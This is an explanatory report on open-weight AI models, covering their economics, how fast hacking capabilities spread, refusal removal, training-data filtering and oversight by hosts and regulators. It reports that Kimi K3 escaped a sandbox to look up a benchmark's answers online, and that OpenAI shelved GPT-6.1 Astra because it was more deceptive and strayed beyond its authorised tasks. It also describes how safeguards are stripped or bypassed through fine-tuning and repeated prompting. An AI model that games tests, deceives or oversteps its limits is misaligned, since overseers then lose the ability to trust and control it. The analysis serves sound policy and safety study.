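Spending on open-weight models is a poor measure of their success, because a free product can win while earning very little. When proprietary Unix lost to Linux, its sales fell. But Anthropic's sales were growing fast in late 2026, and most of the other signs also point towards a market split between open and closed models. Nagle, however, thinks businesses are hesitating over open models as they once did over Linux. If habit is the main obstacle, customers should leave closed developers as they get used to open models, even while closed models remain somewhat better.

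Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* describes a similar choice between two futures. In one, open developers earn enough to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI for decades. In the other, they focus instead on making models efficient and easy to modify. The second seems more likely while frontier models are improving this fast. It would resemble the phone market, with open models doing most of the routine work and a few closed ones earning most of the profit.

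The software around AI models may follow the history of Linux more closely than the models themselves. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* cites the Model Context Protocol, a free standard from Anthropic for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The protocol now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, and both closed and open-weight models can use it. Companies can share a standard or a library cheaply and improve it together, which they cannot yet do with a frontier model.

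It is too early to rule out a broader win for open-weight models. In 1992 Andrew Tanenbaum, a leading expert on operating systems, called Linux obsolete and expected another free system to replace it within a few years. Twenty years later, Linux servers outsold all other Unix servers. A marked slowdown in progress at the frontier would be the best reason to expect open-weight models to repeat that success, because free models could then soon match nearly everything closed developers sell.

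## How do open weights change how quickly capabilities spread?

Open weights let people use a capability without anyone's permission, usually within months of its first appearance in a closed model. This helps broadcasters working in minority languages, as well as criminals whose accounts Anthropic or OpenAI would have closed. Researchers have measured hacking better than any other dangerous capability, and in mid-2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

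### From one laboratory to a home computer

A new capability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer decides who can use it. Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone can rent it from a host or run it on a large enough server. Later, smaller models reach the same level on hardware that one person can afford, so people can use the capability at home with no company keeping a record.

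Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that frontier capabilities have reached consumer hardware in a year or less. According to Epoch's text on Longterm Wiki, the best models that fit on a single top gaming card, which cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

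A September 2026 comparison by Mozilla suggests that people with cheap hardware are still limited to much weaker models. On the Intelligence Index, another score from Artificial Analysis, the best model that ran on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size trailed the closed leader by only three points, so most of the single-chip gap comes from using a small model rather than an open-weight one. Most people who want a strong model are therefore better off renting a large one from a host.

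| Who can use the capability | Time since a closed model first had it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's customers | None | An account and the developer's consent |
| Anyone who can pay a host or run a server | About two to ten months, depending on the test | An open-weight model that has caught up |
| Anyone with a good gaming computer | 6 to 12 months (Epoch AI, 2025) | A card costing under $2,500 |

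### How fast the price falls

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score over time on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

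That example is extreme. On average, the price of a given score fell by 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original price is left after a year (0.53⁴), a roughly 13-fold fall. Prices drop fastest when a capability is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

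Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT, estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. Mozilla finds that the cheapest model in GPT-4's class became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, which is only threefold a year. Mozilla tracked an old capability, so much of its period probably fell in the slower phase. It also used list prices, which miss the saving when a newer model needs fewer tokens for the same job.

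Open weights explain only part of the decline in prices. GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model, and better chips and methods make both closed and open-weight models cheaper. Competition between hosts pushes open-weight prices down further.

### Local languages, offline use and private data

Mozilla's report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. The language has almost no commercial market, so a company that charges for its models by the token has little reason to serve it well. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

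Private data is another reason to want the weights, since a hospital can use them without sending patient records to the developer.

None of this requires permission, but much of it doesn't require a frontier model either. The farmer needs only a small model that recognises a few diseases, and would hardly notice if developers waited six months before publishing the weights of their strongest models. The hospital might lose more, since a better model could find things in its records that the current one misses. The general benefits of open weights are therefore a weak argument for publishing the newest and largest model immediately.

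### How far hacking ability lags

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared open-weight and closed models on two kinds of hacking test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. AISI then looked for the closed model with a success rate similar to the open-weight model's and counted the months between their releases.

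The second kind is a simulated company network that a model must work through from start to finish. One network has about 20 computers and 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and recorded how far it got on average.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
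| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. When a model stalls halfway, the testers also can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The networks have no human defenders and set off no alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

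The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

In a later Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) put the lag at 6 to 7 months, using a version of Epoch's Capabilities Index restricted to cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the newer GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

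Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after GPT-5.5. Counted from release to release, as AISI does it, the lag was still at the short end of AISI's range. Lee and Barry counted back from mid-October instead, which makes the gap look as if it grew over the summer. By October, though, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171.

Attacks also cost less to run with open-weight models. At list prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker may accept that because about 70 runs cost the same as one with Claude.

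### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used software that directs an AI agent to find and exploit weaknesses. Security teams originally developed such tools to test their own defences. The NCSC says attacks have become cheaper largely because people can easily get these tools and combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

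The resellers sell access to someone else's model in breach of its terms, so their customers may well be using closed models. The NCSC gave no breakdown between the two routes, and nobody can yet say how much of the rise would have happened without open weights.

The agents exploited only known kinds of weakness, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected connection, but found them faster and more thoroughly than a person would. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone designs a quieter tool. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

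Three weeks earlier, the agency had sounded less certain that attacks were rising. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities but said experts had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, since attacks may have grown a lot, but much less than the number of known vulnerabilities. Counts of attacks also depend on victims noticing and reporting them, which takes time.

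### What open weights add to the danger

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose 1,000 criminals want a model that is good at hacking, and 600 of them can already get one through a reseller or a stolen account. Publishing the weights of an equally good model gives the other 400 access. It also helps the 600, because they no longer depend on access that a provider can cut off. The marginal risk is therefore greater than the harm done by the 400 newcomers, but less than all the harm done by the 1,000 criminals.

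People can also abuse access to closed models. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation used thousands of false accounts, and a criminal needs only one. Anthropic has also studied attackers who misused its models, and found that people no longer need exceptional technical skill to operate at every stage of an attack. It expects the software around a model to increasingly distinguish dangerous attackers from the rest. If so, many attackers would gain more from better software than from a better model.

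A closed developer can detect misuse, ban the user and improve its safeguards afterwards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never got past Claude's. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so their choice of techniques deserves some suspicion. But AISI, which has no such interest, also had little trouble getting past the safeguards of earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers just asked again a few times.

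The answer also depends on what a new release is compared with. Lawfare considered open-weight models "extremely useful" for various hacking tasks even before GLM-5.3, citing an independent test in which Kimi K2.5 did well on structured tasks but less well at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model slightly better than GLM-5.3 would now add little, because attackers already have GLM-5.3. Each developer in a series of such releases could truthfully say that its model added little, yet after ten releases the total increase might be large. Marginal risk is the right way to judge one release, but someone also has to track the total increase across releases.

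### What defenders can do with the same models, and with a few months

Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and Cisco has published open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

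Papadatos seems to be right for now. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker loses little if an agent fails a thousand times, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network once may do as much damage as the attack it was meant to stop.

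The lag gives defenders time to act first. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 came out about four months later with broadly similar abilities. Software makers have been repairing faults at record speed. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

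Still, a security fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this with Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). Mozilla publishes its security fixes before it ships them to users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to produce working attacks on six releases that didn't yet contain them, for roughly $1,000 each. If the cost of hacking fell at Roodman and Bye's general rate, the same attack would cost less than $80 a year later, though nobody has shown that hacking costs fall that fast.

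Mozilla can respond by shortening the wait, and most people's browsers update themselves. A hospital may run old software on its scanners for years because replacing it is expensive or the manufacturer has closed. A four-month lag is long enough to fix a browser, but even two years might not be enough for the scanner. Keeping such equipment off the internet is a more useful precaution.

On 1 December 2026, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them should solve it between April and July 2027. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

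### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

In early autumn, Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". By then, GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He accepted there would have been more attacks, but expected existing trends to speed up rather than risk to jump suddenly. He contrasted his view with that of Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, who had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

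A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view, "but I'm nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains its software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. But he noted that finding a vulnerability is only one part of an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, an attacker would also have to get people to visit a prepared website.

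The NCSC's November account mostly fits Lambert's prediction. Attackers became faster and more numerous, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, and public infrastructure did not collapse.

The quiet start to the autumn is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been open in April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had spent four months using Mythos to repair software. Criminals who got the weights in April would have faced none of those repairs. GLM-5.3 also scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index, so Lambert went too far in saying that it had crossed the same threshold "by all measures". The quiet may be evidence that the four-month delay worked, which would be a reason to want a delay next time.

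### What the novice trial says about biology

There is no comparable series of lags for biology, and the best experiment is already old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave real laboratory tasks to 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use mid-2025 AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone.

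Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), too few for the trial to detect much short of an enormous effect on completion. Results on the individual tasks are a little more informative. The group with AI did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

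The trial is good evidence that a chatbot did not make most beginners competent at laboratory work in the summer of 2025. Much of the difficulty was in handling the materials, and written advice only partly helps with that. No experienced biologists took part, so the trial can't show how much a chatbot would help them.

The trial is also weak evidence about the models of December 2026. GPT-5 came out as the trial was ending, and an open-weight model passed it on Epoch AI's general index in April 2026. The trial is therefore a rough guide to the help a beginner could get from freely available weights early in 2026, if general scores reflect usefulness in a laboratory. Later open-weight models are considerably stronger. A new trial would need to include them, ideally without their safeguards, since someone planning harm would use them that way.

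## What oversight remains once weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor most of the model's users, refuse them access or take the model back. Most oversight therefore happens before publication, while the developer is deciding what to train on, what to test and whether to publish. Hosting sites and cloud companies can make misuse harder afterwards, but they can't stop someone who already has a copy. Publication also lets anyone examine the weights without the owner's permission, a kind of oversight that closed models don't allow.

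### What a developer can still do

| Task | Closed model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch how people use it | Can check every request and answer | Sees only the customers of its own hosted service |
| Refuse a customer | Can close the account | Can close the account, but the person can use another host or run a copy |
| Repair a fault | Can change the model for everyone at once | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
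| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can delete its own upload, but other copies remain |
| Learn of incidents | Has its own records as well as reports | Depends mostly on other people's reports |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If outsiders had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could not have undone the release.

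In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to find a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot had published the model's weights in late July, so it could train its next model to behave better but could not change the copies that people had already downloaded.

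Closed developers have less control than the table may suggest. They can see what people ask their models but not what people do with the answers, and banned users can return with false accounts. Their control also depends on keeping the weights secret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but their *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief could strip the safeguards from one of the strongest models available and would have no reputation or business to protect.

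Developers who publish a model's weights keep some control over people who rent the model from them, but they lose other powers. For example, a closed service can add a hidden mark to its images so that others can recognise them as AI-made, while someone running published weights can leave the mark out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point. Zhipu, the developer of GLM, wrote it with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, and has little reason to exaggerate what a developer loses by publishing.

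### Why publication is permanent and safeguards are not

A model is a set of files, and every download creates another complete copy. If the developer and the main hosting sites delete their copies, casual users may have trouble finding the model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier, but a determined person can still get the model from someone who saved it or uploaded it elsewhere. Products built on the model also keep its faults until their makers install a corrected version.

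A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward. If it waits three months, users lose three months of benefits, but publishing too early may do harm that nobody can undo. Waiting is therefore worth something whenever the developer is unsure about the risk, though much less if somebody else has already published an equally capable model.

People who run a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards because they control all the software. A closed service usually combines a model trained to refuse dangerous requests with separate programs that check the questions and answers. Someone running a private copy can leave out those programs. They can also change the model's refusals, which are part of its weights. Refusal training tends to leave the underlying knowledge in place, so further training can make the model use it again.

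Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A hospital that trains a model on its own medical notes could therefore make the model less safe without knowing it. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss such changes.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most make this expensive and tedious. That is still worth doing, because many people who would misuse a model have little money or patience.

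### Testing the worst version first

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to build the most dangerous version an attacker could make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. They also trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

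Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous abilities in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this threshold, so Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It did worse than o3 in hacking.

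According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues admit that the release might slightly increase what people could do with open-weight models in biology. They did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

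This is a much better test than checking whether a model refuses bad requests, because an attacker will remove the refusals. But it can only estimate what an attacker could do with the methods of August 2025. The weights will still be available in 2028, when people will have better training methods and software to use with the model. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

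Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that before testing, developers should describe the attacker they have in mind, including skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. OpenAI did some of this. Without such a description, "safe" could mean safe from a student working for a weekend or from a government laboratory working for a year. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

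### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model never learns something, an attacker can't recover it just by removing the model's refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full set of documents and some on a filtered one. Their program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. A milder filter used a second program in the final stage to read the flagged documents and keep those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

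The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the targeted subjects. The filtering still limited their performance on those subjects after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person with such a tool could read the information directly, so the model might not help much. That is true when the information is a single fact on a web page, but it is less convincing when a strong model can read a hundred papers and explain how they fit together.

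The models in the experiment were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one could score 50% on a public multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers used harder versions of the test to address this, but the experiment still provides little evidence about whether filtering would work as well on a model the size of Kimi. Larger models may be able to work out missing facts from the harmless material that remains.

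OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology. Halving a dataset probably removes few facts entirely, because important ones appear in many documents. Casper and colleagues also think the details of the filtering matter, but developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

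Constantin reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. Moonshot then compared several models on its own test of how well they could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
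| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Moonshot therefore published a model far better at hacking than its predecessor, despite a real effort to prevent this.

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a large program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Moonshot could probably have lowered the score further only by making the model worse at the work its customers pay for. The cuts may still slow down some attackers, and they have a clear advantage over refusals, because training the model to answer every request doesn't supply the missing material.

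Kimi K3's low score may have been partly accidental. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Claude, which would have included little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, Anthropic's safeguards also limited a competitor's open-weight model, but only briefly, since the jump to 81% came three months later.

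### Making a finished model resist changes

Researchers have also tried to train models so that later changes don't restore dangerous abilities. One technique, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering the training data on ordinary tests. It also prevented models from using dangerous passages included in their prompts, which filtering could not do.

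Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on harmless encyclopedia text. A company could therefore disable it while adapting a model for an innocent purpose. Filtering and circuit breaking worked best together, but the combination still failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the relevant information.

Each failed attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $136 if a chip rents for $4 an hour. The experiment therefore shows that the filtered models could withstand an attack at roughly that cost, while OpenAI planned for an attacker with at least $1 million. A larger model would cost more to retrain, but nobody has shown that filtering would hold against an attacker with that much money.

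Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models have some natural protection, because few people have the computers and expertise to fine-tune them. This protection is weaker than it seems, since one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else.

### Publishing in stages

A developer can also give access to a small group, then to paying customers, and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. Moonshot's eleven-day delay before publishing Kimi K3's weights worked somewhat like this, though Moonshot probably had commercial reasons too. The British and American governments used the time to test the model's hacking ability, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes.

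TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that on 41 tasks involving flaws in a part of the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on 20 tasks on average. It also reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The way Moonshot hosted the model meant the agencies could run only some of their usual tests, so their overall estimate was less certain.

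Governments and software makers thus had some warning before anyone could download K3. But eleven days is very little time to examine a new model, and the sandbox escape drew attention only in August. Testing a hosted model also doesn't show what people could turn it into with further training. And if testing does find a problem, the developer still has to be willing to withhold the weights. Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule and waited only twelve days before publishing those of K3.1 Pro.

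Özcan and colleagues want developers to open their models step by step as evidence of safety accumulates. They acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A careful developer may therefore lose customers and only briefly delay public access to the capability. Zhipu has accepted part of the principle. Its framework with Concordia AI says that developers who plan to publish weights should take precautions at a lower level of dangerous ability than closed developers do, because they can't add controls later. The framework appeared in November 2026, after GLM-5.3 was already public, so Zhipu's next large release will be its first real test.

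### Hosting sites

After a model is published, hosting sites have the most obvious power to limit its spread. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models (models with their refusals removed) in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2026). The news site Transformer reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with this or a similar label in July. These are only about 0.2% of the models on the site, but their labels make them easy to find.

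Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. In early October, the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, as well as an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose official weights had been public for only a week. Models from other uploaders also remained, even though their names or descriptions mentioned offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

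The rules depend on what a model is for, which is hard to judge. Companies hire people to attack their systems to find weaknesses, and those people need a model that doesn't refuse. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, feels "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, points out that a criminal who can remove safeguards is a smaller problem than a website that offers the result to everyone.

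Woodward's point seems right, and it supports removing at least the models advertised for attacks. Hugging Face could find many of them with a simple search. Uploaders would then choose blander names, but fewer casual criminals would find the models.

Hugging Face has also been slow to act on sexual images, where the purpose is much easier to judge. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a July study by a European watchdog. Seven of the nine leading image tools it tested on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and only 3% of tools had any moderation. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that a journalist sent the company links to models for making sexual images of real people, and it removed only some of them.

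A ban on one site can also move models to another rather than remove them from circulation. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from its payment processors. Civitai's users then organised to re-upload more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

### Cloud companies and chips

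Most people who want to use a very large model have to rent it, and the company that runs it can do much of what a closed developer does. It can check requests, close accounts and keep records for the police. At least for the strongest models, this makes cloud companies a more promising control point than hosting sites, which can see only that someone downloaded a file.

Not every company wants this role. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto start-up that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. The company advertises that its model does the offensive hacking and security testing that other models refuse. One less careful host is enough to serve customers whom the others turn away. Still, the start-up is a known business, so investigators would at least know where to ask, which they would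 not for a copy running on a criminal's own server.

Governments can also restrict the chips that large models need. America limits exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, but the limits are hard to enforce. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. Export limits mainly affect who can train large models and offer them to many customers. They don't reveal how a chip's owner uses it, and they can't keep a model away from a criminal in a country where the chips are sold freely.

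Oversight through cloud companies and chip restrictions also weakens as home computers become able to run more capable models, because people can then use those models without a cloud company or a restricted chip.

### What outsiders can check

Published weights make oversight through independent testing much easier, because anyone can run the model and publish what they find. CAISI, for example, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Researchers could have found this through Moonshot's own service, but they would have had to trust the company to run the model it claimed to. Weights also let outsiders test what a criminal could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

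Outsiders need the developer's help to study a closed model in this depth. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

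This serious and fairly critical review shows that a closed developer can allow real scrutiny. But the public can't check all of it. The public version leaves out some examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers have to take METR's word for this, and METR had to rely on Anthropic for material.

If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, outsiders could have tested the model for hidden aims themselves, but they would have learned nothing about how well Anthropic monitors the copies that work inside the company. Assessing that monitoring requires access to the company's records and staff, which an open-weight developer can also keep private.

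OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows how far oversight depends on the developer. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Safety chief Saachi Jain said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

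Only OpenAI could make this decision, because nobody else controlled the model. The decision seems to have been responsible, but outsiders could not examine how bad GPT-6.1 Astra was or compare it with models that OpenAI had considered good enough to sell. If OpenAI had released it anyway, customers might have taken months to notice the deception. Moonshot or Meta could also shelve an open-weight model, but only before publishing its weights. OpenAI would have had an advantage if it had discovered the problem after release, because it could still have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra.

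Developers could get some of the benefits of both approaches by giving auditors full access to a model before its release, which Bengio and colleagues list as an available measure. Auditors could then examine the inside of a closed model, or try to remove the safeguards of an open-weight one, while the developer could still change its release plans. But unless the law requires otherwise, the developer chooses the auditors and how long they have.

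## Can rules written for a few developers work when others publish weights?

Rules written for a few developers can bind them until they publish a model's weights, but do little about people who change the model afterwards. The main European and American laws cover companies that train very large models, whether or not they publish the weights, but these laws barely apply to someone who removes the safeguards from a copy. If the leading laboratories agreed to stop at some level of ability, open-weight developers outside the agreement could still reach that level in about three to six months.

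### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, uploading weights to a public site counts as putting a model on the market. Moonshot therefore has the same duties as Mistral in Paris.

Every developer must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to firms that build on the model, but Article 53 exempts open-source developers from both duties. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

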